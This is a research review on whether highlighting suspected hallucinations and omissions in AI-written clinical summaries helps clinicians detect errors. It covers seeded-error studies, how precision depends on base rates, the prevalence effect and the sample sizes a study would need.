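Without highlights or warnings, clinicians in the control arm of the study by Bedi and colleagues found about half of the omissions listed in the answer key, and Lyell and colleagues' students avoided about half of the prescribing errors when the software was off. Both results fall near the middle of the range. A reasonable first guess is that clinicians who edit a summary with the record open will catch a third to a half of the planted errors without highlighting. A small pilot with the actual summaries and planted errors would give a better estimate.

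## What highlighting changes in the studies so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that plants errors in AI clinical summaries, highlights some of them and measures which ones clinicians catch. The evidence on highlighting comes from studies that do only some of these things.

Bedi and colleagues come closest to a seeded-error study of highlighting in clinical summaries. They had clinicians check AI summaries with and without flags, but relied on natural errors and on whatever their system flagged. Four other teams tested highlighting on people who weren't working as clinicians. Kamei and colleagues planted errors, as did Sarti and colleagues. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, coloured the numbers in an AI search tool's answers by the model's confidence. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025),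 in *HoT*, highlighted the facts that an AI's answer relied on. Parambath and colleagues tested clinicians but gave them links to sources instead of warnings, as did Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

| Study | Readers | What they checked | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians, all co-authors | Summaries of clinic visits and hospital stays | Planted errors, independent readers |
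| Kamei and colleagues | 12 employees and crowdworkers | Answers about a fictional company | Clinicians, unflagged errors in the main experiment |
| Sarti and colleagues | 24 translators | Translated medical abstracts and social media posts | Clinicians, a long source to search |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | 120 online workers | Search answers about cars | Clinicians, a source record |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 63 students | Answers to maths and reading questions | Clinicians, flags on suspected errors |
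| Parambath and colleagues | 46 clinicians | Summaries of invented patients' records | Planted errors, flags, a comparison group |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Answers to dermatology questions | Summaries, flags on suspected errors |

### Three clinicians and 75 reviews

In the study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents with their AI-written summaries. They highlighted important content that each summary had left out, then edited the summary. They saw the system's flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random.

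| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or the system flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Hallucinated sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The first row, the study's main result, counts the system's flags as detections. The flags alone covered 56.7 percent of the omissions, so clinicians who found no omissions themselves would still have scored higher with flags than the study's clinicians did without them. The clinicians found another 22.3 percent that the system had not flagged, for a total of 79.0 percent.

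A total like that could arise even if the flags had no effect on the clinicians. They would still find about half of the omissions, and the system would flag 57 percent. If the two sets were independent, together they would cover about 78 percent of the omissions, or somewhat less if people and software tend to find the same ones, as they probably do. The first row therefore shows how many omissions either the clinician or the system had marked by the end of a review. This is useful for judging the system, but it is almost no evidence that flags change what clinicians do.

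The second row is better evidence. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by 9.9 points, but if the flags made no difference, chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 8 percent of the time (one-sided p = 0.08). A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give about 16 percent.

The results for each clinician show how much the choice of endpoint matters.

| | Own highlights, without flags | Own highlights, with flags | Own highlights or flags |
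|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 70% | 71% | 84% |
| Clinician 2 | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| Clinician 3 | 20% | 33% | 68% |

On the main measure, the third clinician improved by 48 points, but 35 of those points came from omissions that the system flagged and the clinician never highlighted. Counting the system's flags as detections will make a tool look most helpful for readers who find the fewest errors themselves.

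The published averages also give rough estimates of the rates used in the break-even formula. With flags on, the clinicians highlighted about 67 percent of the flagged omissions and 51 percent of the unflagged ones, compared with 50 percent of all omissions without flags. So the flags may have helped with the omissions they marked, without any visible loss on the others. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because we don't know how many of the unflagged omissions the clinicians would have found without flags. If the unflagged omissions were easier to find, there could be a loss that doesn't show in the averages.

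For hallucinations, the flags probably didn't cause the rise from 47 to 56 percent, because clinicians edited flagged hallucinations no more often than unflagged ones (51 versus 58 percent). The researchers didn't record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so we can't tell how many of those edits the flags prompted.

The finished summaries don't show a benefit either. By GPT-5's count, editing removed about the same number of omissions in both arms. Clinicians may still have found more omissions with flags on, since a clinician can highlight a missing fact and then decide it isn't worth adding to the summary.

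Average review time was nearly the same in both arms. Each average is uncertain by about a minute and a half in either direction, so flags could still shorten or lengthen a review by up to two minutes without the difference being detectable in the study.

The clinicians rated the annotations on a five-point scale after each of two sessions, giving six responses. The average scores were 3.8 for trust, 3.7 for the helpfulness of the hallucination flags, 3.5 for the helpfulness of the omission flags and 3.3 for the effect on the clinicians' confidence. These scores are mildly positive, but the clinicians helped write the paper. They also rated the hallucination flags more helpful than the omission flags, even though there is no evidence in the edits that the hallucination flags worked.

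An earlier version of the system produced the flags in this study, and the researchers could not reproduce them from the current version's scores. The results therefore don't apply to the system at the settings for which Bedi and colleagues report its accuracy.

### Planted errors in company documents

Kamei and colleagues found a clearer benefit in an easier task. Their readers had five minutes for three multiple-choice questions about each AI-written answer, and could open the fictional company's documents with a click. The researchers planted up to two errors in each answer: one statement that contradicted the documents and one that the documents didn't support.

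The readers used four displays, with 20 answers in each. The first had no highlights, and the second marked every suspicious sentence in the same colour. The third used two colours to separate contradictions from unsupported statements, and the fourth added a short explanation of each flag.

| | No highlights | One colour | Two colours | Two colours and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions answered correctly | 78.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
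| Questions about contradictions | 70.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Questions about unsupported statements | 72.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Questions about correct text | 89.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Average time when readers finished | 153 s | 153 s | 162 s | 166 s |
| Readers ran out of time | 9.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |

Readers clearly answered more questions correctly with any of the three kinds of highlighting than with none. Each reader answered 60 questions per display and, on average, got between five and six more right with the two-colour version than with no highlighting. Most of the gain was on questions about the planted errors. The differences between the three highlighted displays were small enough to be due to chance.

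This is close to a best case for highlighting, because the detector flagged every sentence with a planted error and few correct ones. Readers could also use a quiz question about a particular policy to find the part of the answer to check, which may be why they got 70 percent of the questions about contradictions right without any highlights. A clinician reading a discharge summary has no such question as a guide. The readers also didn't have to correct anything, and someone who picks the right option in a quiz could still leave the wrong sentence in a summary.

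Highlighting didn't make the readers faster. Among reviews finished within the five-minute limit, those with two colours took about 11 percent longer than those with one, after adjustment for differences between readers and texts. Readers ran out of time slightly more often with the richer displays, though that difference could be due to chance. Leaving out the unfinished reviews therefore probably makes the richer displays look faster than they were.

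After the main experiment, the same 12 people read 20 more answers with two-colour highlighting. The researchers had reversed the labels in ten of them. Readers got 78.6 percent of the questions right on those ten and 90.0 percent on the other ten. The lower score is almost the same as the score without highlights in the main experiment, so the wrong labels may have cancelled the benefit of highlighting without lowering accuracy further. The comparison is loose, though, because the texts with reversed labels may have been harder, and everyone read this set last, when they were most practised and most tired.

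There was no clear sign that readers opened the source documents more often when the labels were wrong, even though the instructions warned that the cues were imperfect. If clinicians behave the same way, they won't notice a failing detector in time to start checking more.

### Highlights that vouch for the text

Nguyen and colleagues tested highlights meant to show which statements in an answer have a basis in the question, whereas uncertainty highlighting marks the statements that may be wrong. Their method prompts a language model to mark the key facts in a question and the places in its answer where it uses them, so that a reader can match the two by colour.

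The 63 students each judged ten AI answers as right or wrong, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 s | 62 s |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

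Students with highlights were about a quarter faster, and they were more accurate when the answer was right. But they accepted 45 percent of wrong answers, compared with 28 percent without highlights. In signal detection terms, they were more reluctant to challenge an answer (c rose from about 0.1 to 0.4) and seem to have been slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.1).

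Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are right much more than half the time. This is correct, but overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a safety check. If 95 of 100 answers were right, then at the students' rates, people would judge 83 of the 100 correctly with highlights and 78 or 79 without. But with highlights they would catch an average of 2.7 of the five wrong answers, compared with 3.6 without. A study of clinical summaries that reported only the share of sentences readers judged correctly could therefore present a drop in error detection as an improvement.

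Chanda and colleagues found something similar among physicians, most of them experienced dermatologists. The physicians answered exam-style questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with excerpts from its sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

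Physicians abandoned correct answers more often when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which sources looked supportive. A physician already persuaded by the wrong answer might also have read its sources more generously.

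Sources can also protect people from errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave its sources. The two results are compatible, because people can see the mistake when a source plainly doesn't support the claim, but find it more convincing when the source seems to.

This matters for summaries because a passage in the record can seem to confirm a false statement, as the admission note does in the lisinopril example. A tool that marks well-supported sentences or links each sentence to a single passage could make such an error harder to catch than it would be in plain text. The same tool might work well for catching an invented dose that matches nothing in the record.

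### Colour-coded confidence in a search tool

Spatharioti and colleagues tested warnings on people who were completing a task rather than looking for errors. Participants used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The tool marked a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. One group saw only the red marks, another also saw green marks on the more certain measurements, and a third saw plain text.

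Every participant compared three pairs of cars. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for the first two pairs, so most participants chose correctly whichever display they saw. For the third pair, the researchers withheld the measurements when the model generated its first reply, which often contained a wrong number generated with low confidence.

On that third pair, 26 percent of the people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53 percent of those who saw red marks and 58 percent of those who saw red and green. Highlighting roughly doubled the success rate, which is a large effect, but only raised it to about the 50 percent expected from guessing between two cars. The plain-text group did worse than guessing because the wrong number led them to the wrong car.

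In the search logs, 19 people with plain text asked the tool to compare both cars in a single question, and only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question in either of the last two tasks. Among people with coloured numbers, 5 of 24 followed up in the second task, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 in the third, when it was usually wrong. The extra checking was therefore mostly in the task where the answer was usually wrong, although about half of the people in that task still didn't check.

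Green marks did no visible harm here, although there has been concern about messages such as "Cancer Absent" beside mammograms. But the experiment was designed so that the wrong numbers would be red, so it had little chance of showing what happens when a wrong number is green.

### What people prefer and what helps them

Kamei and colleagues asked their 12 readers to rank the four displays by usefulness. The readers tended to prefer displays with more information, with the version that included explanations at the top, and this pattern was unlikely to be due to chance. But they were not measurably more accurate with the explanations than with two colours alone.

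The explanations may have replaced some of the checking. Readers opened the source documents 12.3 times per 20 answers with two-colour highlighting and 9.1 times when the display also explained each flag. The evidence for that drop is weak (p = 0.06), but some readers wrote that the explanations let them answer immediately or served as excerpts of the source. Relying on the explanations was sensible in this experiment because the detector was nearly always right. With a less reliable detector, readers might still prefer the display with explanations but notice fewer of the detector's mistakes.

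In the search experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, by contrast, coloured numbers doubled accuracy on the hard task but did not raise ratings. People rated their search experience at 4.2 out of 5 with plain text, 3.9 with red marks and 3.7 with red and green. They also rated the tool as slightly more reliable with plain text. These rating differences could all be chance, but someone choosing a display by its ratings would have had no reason to pick either of the two that improved accuracy.

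People also disagree about the same display. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which compared ways of showing a language model's uncertainty, some participants found that marks on individual words guided their attention to what needed checking, while others called the marks "visual noise". Clinicians who tried Parambath and colleagues' display liked that it had no permanent citation or confidence marks, because they could read without interruption, and they rated its usability 86 out of 100. But the summaries contained no planted errors, so we don't know whether clinicians who choose what to check would choose the wrong sentences.

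Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that ratings of satisfaction and confidence can't stand in for measures of whether people rely on AI appropriately. These ratings are still useful to a hospital, because clinicians may switch off highlighting that annoys them. They should help the hospital choose among displays that have already been shown to improve detection.

### From short texts to a long record

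A flag can prompt people to check the passage it marks. This finding is the most likely to hold for clinicians because it doesn't depend on special knowledge. The effect appeared with car measurements and possibly with omissions in real summaries. Readers of the company documents answered more questions correctly with highlights, but there was no clear evidence that they opened the documents more often.

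The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over, because checking took little effort in the experiments where highlighting worked best. The car shoppers only had to ask the tool again, and the researchers had arranged for the second reply to be right. Kamei and colleagues put the source documents one click away. The hospital records in Bedi and colleagues' clinician study averaged 115 sentences, and another set that they left out averaged 358. A clinician who sees a flag on the apixaban dose in the invented discharge summary may have to search several notes and then decide which one is current. Some clinicians will instead glance at the flag, find the dose plausible and move on. If the flag also opened the right part of the record, the task would be more like those in the experiments.

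Medical knowledge could increase or reduce the benefit of highlighting. Readers of the fictional company documents could not recognise an error without the source. A clinician may notice an impossible dose unaided, in which case the flag adds little. Even an expert would see nothing wrong with a false "No known drug allergies", so flagging it could bring a larger benefit than the average in these studies.

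The studies give little evidence that flags save time. Review time didn't change for the three clinicians, the readers of company documents were no faster with highlights, and the car shoppers spent extra time on follow-up questions. The large time saving was in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where the highlights presented the text as reliable and people missed more errors.

Sarti and colleagues found that no type of highlighting made translators consistently faster. Compared with their own speed without highlights, two thirds of the translators were slower with highlights on medical abstracts, some taking up to twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. The translators did the work without highlights last, so practice may have affected the comparison, but the result for medical text is still not encouraging. Editing times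 also tended to be longer when more text was highlighted.

Highlighting could still save time on very long records, where a clinician can't read everything and flags could replace a search. But the saving would come from leaving most of the summary unchecked, and these studies provide very little evidence about errors in unmarked text. The main experiment by Kamei and colleagues had no such errors for clinicians to miss. The three clinicians still found about half of the unflagged omissions, but they were asked to search the whole source for missing content and spent more than 11 minutes on each review.

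## Realistic error rates and the effect of rarity

Most experiments so far have shown people more errors than they would see at work. Half of the answers in Nguyen and colleagues' pool were wrong. Biro and colleagues made errors rarer but still planted them in four of 18 drafts. If real summaries contain fewer errors, a larger share of the flags will be false, and clinicians may check less carefully. A realistic rate is hard to choose because published figures range from 1.5 percent of sentences to 97 percent of notes.

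### What the published rates count

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) reports the lowest hallucination rate, from a study at Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe. According to Fox and colleagues, 50 doctors labelled 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes for the study. Bedi and colleagues instead had GPT-5 label summaries that Llama-3.3-70B had written from five kinds of text, including clinic conversations and hospital records.

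Other researchers counted whole documents. In a pilot at a Californian health system in July and August 2024, physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinic visits (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). Kornblith (2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

The largest count is in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), which covers a summary tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, in a seven-hospital health system. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and checked each one.

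| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Pimenta | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Bedi and colleagues | 4.4–8.5% of summary sentences | 3.3% of sentences in clinic conversations, 15% in hospital records |
| Yesil Science | 11.8% of statements | Not reported |
| Taylor | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
| Kornblith | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |

The units explain part of the range. If a share p of sentences is wrong and errors occur independently, a summary of n sentences has at least one error with probability

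1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1.47 percent of sentences contained hallucinations and these occurred independently, 36 percent of 30-sentence summaries would have at least one, not far from the 42 percent that Kornblith found. At 4.4 percent of sentences, the share would be 74 percent. Real errors cluster, so the true shares are probably lower. Fox and colleagues estimate that their 618 confirmed findings represent about 265 distinct errors, all in 177 of the 565 notes.

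Omission rates depend on how much the summary condenses the record. In Bedi and colleagues' collection, clinic notes are a little over half as long as the conversation, while hospital summaries are about a seventh as long as the record, so the model has to leave out much more when it writes a hospital summary. Their omission figures come from a small sample that clinicians also labelled, and the clinicians' totals were nearly the same.

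Some of these rates are doubtful for other reasons. Physicians in the pilot Taylor describes could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rate was probably higher. In a check of five summaries, the Epic detector's results differed from physicians' judgments on 3 percent of statements. If all of those differences were false alarms, they could account for about a quarter of the 11.8 percent.

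Serious errors are much rarer. Taylor reports that 5.3 percent of notes had an error that the physician considered a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), physicians compared accounts of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether an AI or a physician had written them. They found an average of 2.91 errors per AI account and 1.82 per physician account, but only six of the AI's errors and five of the physicians' had the potential for permanent harm. Kornblith reports three errors that severe. A clinician might therefore see a serious error in about one summary in 20, or fewer, whereas the invented discharge summary has two.

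Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 confirmed findings as critical. The share is high because their definition covers any error that would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a much lower threshold than permanent harm, and because their filters had already removed most of the minor errors.

### The counting method can matter more than the tool

Fox and colleagues measured how much a failure rate depends on the reviewer. They reviewed the same candidate errors from 115 of their notes in four ways.

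| Reviewer | Instruction | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 54.8% |
| Both models, with another to break ties | Strict | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 96.5% |

Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate error if it had any defensible reason to. Under the lenient one, it kept anything, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record. The notes were the same each time, so the difference between 28 and 97 percent was not due to the scribes' quality.

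Fox and colleagues cite similar gaps in two vendor studies. In one, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of AI notes, while clinicians without such help found them in 6.2 percent. In the other, the rate fell from 35.2 to 9.1 percent when the researchers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported.

Clinicians seem to judge the AI more strictly when someone else searches for the errors. An independent clinician reviewed four candidate errors that the models had rejected and called all four genuine, as the team's physician had done with nine others. Clinicians may overlook many errors but recognise them once someone points them out. However, these two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree. Clinicians working separately can also disagree a lot. Two clinicians working with Bedi and colleagues checked 228 summary sentences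 from hospital records. One marked 12 hallucinations and the other marked six, with only four in common.

The error rate also depends on which consultations are used. With the same three scribes and the same strict review, Fox and colleagues found errors in 43 percent of notes from recorded UK consultations with actors, but in 14 percent of notes from a small set of scripts written by a team member who didn't know which errors the others were trying to provoke. Across all the notes, the rate was 31 percent, or 25 percent excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might not produce.

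A study therefore can't safely use another study's error rate. Researchers should sample the output of the tool they are testing and count only errors that meet their rules for planted errors. If they count every imperfection, they may find one in nearly every note. Planting a wrong dose in nearly every summary would then apply the rate of trivial errors to dangerous ones.

Published error rates also lag behind the latest models. Fox and colleagues collected some of the most recent notes, between June and August 2026, but the products came without version numbers. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* identifies the model in the Stanford University pilot as Gemini 2.5 Pro. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) adds that physicians used the AI's text in their final note for 57 percent of 384 discharges, and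 that missing details remain the main concern. Neither gives an error rate per sentence. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but nobody appears to have published a per-sentence rate for clinical summaries by the models released this autumn.

### Why flags look better when errors are common

Flag precision depends on the base rate even if the detector stays the same. Let p be the share of sentences that are wrong, s the flag sensitivity and f the share of correct sentences that the detector flags. Bayes' rule gives

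precision = s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

Bedi and colleagues report that 4.4 percent of sentences in clinic notes were hallucinated. The system flagged 13.7 percent of all sentences, including 87.5 percent of the hallucinated ones. Flagged hallucinations therefore made up 0.875 × 4.4 = 3.85 percent of all sentences, and false flags made up 13.7 − 3.85 = 9.85 percent. The other 95.6 percent of sentences were correct, so the share of correct sentences that were flagged, f, was 9.85 / 95.6, or 10.3 percent. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that were hallucinated, was 3.85 / 13.7, or 28 percent.

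The next table applies the same detector to 100 summaries of 30 sentences each.

| Sentences that are wrong | Errors | Flagged errors | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 44 | 39 | 304 | 11% |
| 4.4% | 132 | 116 | 295 | 28% |
| 10% | 300 | 263 | 278 | 49% |
| 20% | 600 | 525 | 247 | 68% |

At the 1.47 percent error rate that Pimenta reports, there are almost eight false flags for every correct one. In a study with six errors in every summary, two thirds of the flags are correct, so the tool looks far more useful than it would on the ward. Rarity affects medical tests in the same way. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Clinical Impact of 939 Chest Radiographs* cites an example in which 83 percent of a test's positive results are correct when 5 percent of people have the disease, but only 4.5 percent are correct when 0.05 percent have it.

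These precision figures are approximate, partly because they rely on GPT-5's labels. In a sample of 465 sentences from the clinic notes, GPT-5 marked 22 hallucinations, while the two clinicians marked 32 and 28. Clinicians might therefore judge some of the false flags to be correct.

In one clinic note that Bedi and colleagues print in full, the system flagged six of the 33 sentences, and two of the flags were correct. All six were in the treatment plan or the instructions after it. One false flag was on a sentence adding carvedilol, a heart drug, although the system had left the same dose unflagged elsewhere in the note. A reader who saw many notes like this could easily learn to ignore flags on the plan, even though Kornblith found hallucinations and inaccuracies there most often.

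The calculation also assumes that f stays at 10.3 percent, which may not hold for other summarizers. Bedi and colleagues repeated their tests with summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, adjusting the threshold each time so that the system would miss no more errors than before. It then flagged 37 to 62 percent of sentences. They suggest that these models write more sentences that the scoring model rates as only partly supported. Such sentences could be errors or reasonable inferences, but highlighting 62 percent of them gives a reader little help either way. The results also depend on the scoring model. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers, the system had to flag every sentence to meet its target.

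Omission flags are even more numerous. The system marked 29 percent of source sentences in clinic conversations and 62 percent in hospital records. In the longest collection, it marked 236 of the 358 sentences in an average record. Clinicians in the 75-review study saw about 25 omission flags per review, and 18 percent of them matched the answer key.

### The prevalence effect

Rarity may also change how people search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the prevalence effect in 2005 with a task modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers decided whether images of overlapping, see-through everyday objects included a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images had one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who hardly ever find anything get used to answering "no" quickly. When volunteers in a later experiment could correct their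 previous answer, they often caught their own mistakes, which suggests that they had seen some of the missed tools but answered too quickly.

In a 2003 radiology study by Gur and colleagues, fourteen readers interpreted chest X-rays for several kinds of abnormality. The share of abnormal images varied from 2 to 28 percent, which made no clear difference to accuracy as measured by the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one).

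The two results may be compatible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats the prevalence effect as a shift in the response criterion, which the area under the ROC curve doesn't register. In the earlier signal detection example, readers without highlights corrected 50 percent of the errors and wrongly changed 2 percent of the correct sentences. If rarity raised their cut-off by half a standard deviation, they would correct only 31 percent of the errors and wrongly change 0.5 percent of the correct sentences. Their d′ and the area under their ROC curve would stay the same, but many more errors would reach the patient's record. Gur and colleagues also never went below 2 percent, while Wolfe and colleagues found the most misses at 1 percent. (Screening mammograms provide some support for a real effect, since *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports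 that radiologists missed more cancers in routine work than in a laboratory set where cancers were common.)

The number of abnormal images radiologists expect can affect how long they spend on each image, even when the images don't change. Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, gave 22 experienced radiologists 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, and misled some of them about the number of abnormal ones. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analyses this study and a similar one. Radiologists who expected nine abnormal images spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image, and those who expected 22 spent 17 to 18 seconds. But Reed and colleagues found no evidence that expectations affected the radiologists' skill, and Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports their suggestion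 that experiments could therefore include many abnormal cases to save effort. In a study of highlighting, however, clinicians who expect many errors may spend twice as long on correct text as they would at work, which would distort any estimate of how much time highlighting saves.

People may also need feedback to adapt to prevalence. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells, and both groups adjusted their criteria to the prevalence only when they received feedback. Clinicians seldom hear about an error they missed in a summary, but they do find out when a check confirms the text, and after many such checks they may stop opening the record.

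It is unclear how much of this applies to reading text. A clinician spends minutes on a summary and can reread it before signing, which should prevent some of the hasty misses seen with images. However, anyone who looks in the right place can see a tool in a picture, while many errors in a summary can be found only by opening the record. A reader who expects no errors has less reason to open it.

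We also don't know whether readers are affected by how rare errors are per sentence or per summary. If 1.47 percent of sentences are wrong, up to a third of 30-sentence summaries have an error, which might be enough to keep a clinician alert. Serious errors are rare by either measure, and each type of serious error is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, a clinician who often corrects wrong dates could still miss a rare error in an anticoagulant dose.

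It would be reasonable for readers to detect a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. The formula for the best cut-off uses the ratio of correct to wrong sentences, which is 4 when 20 percent of sentences are wrong and 67 when 1.47 percent are. If the consequences of misses and false alarms stay the same, an ideal reader on the ward would need about 17 times as much evidence to mark a sentence wrong as one in the error-rich study, and would miss a larger share of errors. No published experiment appears to have varied the error rate in clinical summaries while keeping the errors themselves the same, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

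### Choosing a rate for a study

The most realistic design uses the tool's natural error rate and a large number of summaries. If one summary in 20 has a serious error, researchers need 600 reviews to give readers 30 chances to catch one, and few studies have enough reading time for that. Long sessions are also a problem because people get worse at detecting targets the longer they search. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* traces this finding to radar operators in the Second World War, whose performance declined within half an hour.

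A cheaper option is to test several error rates in one study. Suppose three groups of clinicians each read 60 summaries, with the same six planted errors in the same places. One group sees no other errors, another sees 12 more and the last sees 48 more. The researchers score only the six shared errors, so any difference between the groups comes from the rate. If the groups catch 40, 50 and 60 percent of them, the researchers can estimate how far detection would fall at the natural rate. If all three catch about half, planting many errors probably doesn't distort the detection rate.

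Each reader should stay at one error rate throughout, because habits formed at one rate carry over to another. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes laboratory work in which most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect failed. A burst of practice with many targets and full feedback did seem to help when people then searched for rare targets. Practice summaries full of errors, with the answers shown afterwards, could therefore make clinicians unusually alert for the rest of a study.

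Most researchers will probably use an enriched set, meaning one with more errors than the tool would produce. The trouble is that enrichment tends to favour highlighting over the no-highlight arm, because it makes the flags more precise. Adding false flags can't fully solve this, because of a simple identity:

share of sentences flagged × precision = s × p

Both sides equal the share of sentences that are flagged errors. If researchers raise p and keep s the same, either the flags must cover more of the text or a larger share of them must be correct. If a 30-sentence summary has six errors and the highlighting marks five of them, precision of 11 percent would require about 40 false flags, but the summary has only 24 correct sentences.

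Researchers can correct the precision afterwards by reweighting. They measure s on wrong sentences and f on correct ones, so they can use Bayes' rule with the natural error rate to calculate what the precision would be on the ward. They can't correct the readers' behaviour in the same way. Suppose two thirds of the flags in an enriched study are correct, and readers catch 80 percent of flagged errors, 20 percent of unflagged errors and 40 percent of errors in summaries without highlights. At the natural rate of 1.47 percent, 100 summaries have 44 errors, and the highlighting marks 39 of them. Reweighting predicts that clinicians would catch 32 errors with highlights and 18 without.

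But those clinicians would see almost eight false flags for each correct one. If they responded by checking only half as many flags, and so caught 40 percent of the flagged errors, they would catch 16 or 17 errors in all, slightly fewer than the 18 predicted without highlights. The researchers couldn't discover this by reweighting, because none of their readers saw flags this imprecise.

Enrichment can also change how readers behave when they see no highlights. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports experiments in which researchers added fake targets to a simulated screening task. People found more of the targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, so they were no better at telling targets from normal images. An enriched study of summaries could likewise make readers more suspicious and so inflate detection in both arms.

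The researchers should also publish the error rate they used, the tool's natural error rate counted by the same rules, and the precision of the flags that readers saw. If they have the resources for one extra group, it should read summaries at the natural error rate with the tool's real flags. This group would see too few serious errors to give a reliable detection rate, but a log of when its members opened the source record would show whether clinicians keep checking flags when most of them are false.

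## Participant workload and the size of a study

Studies with realistic error rates take a lot of clinicians' time. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians working without highlights spent an average of 11.4 minutes per review, so 25 summaries take almost five hours. If one summary in ten has an important error, a reader who has to see 20 such errors needs 200 summaries, which take 38 hours. According to *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, clinic doctors spend nearly 80 minutes a day reviewing charts, so 38 hours equals about 28 working days of chart review.

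Doctors drop out of much smaller studies. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, asked 21 doctors in a Japanese eye department to write two documents for each of six invented patients, which took about an hour in all. Four of the doctors withdrew before starting because they had no time.

Review time depends heavily on the record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of about 7 minutes just to read a simulated primary care record, ranging from under 2 minutes to 20. Editing a scribe's draft took 4.5 minutes on average in the simulations that *For the record* reviews. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians needed 8.4 seconds per source sentence without highlights. At that pace, a clinic conversation of 52 sentences takes 7 minutes and a hospital record of 358 sentences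 takes 50. Using short records therefore takes much less of participants' time, but it leaves out the patients for whom highlighting could save the most time.

### How many errors readers must meet

Call each occasion on which one reader meets one planted error an exposure. If exposures are independent, the number needed in each condition to tell a detection rate p₁ from a rate p₂ is

n = [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

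where p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Telling 60 percent detection from 40 percent takes about 97 exposures per condition. Telling 60 from 50 percent, roughly the gain in the clinicians' own detection that Bedi and colleagues observed, takes 388.

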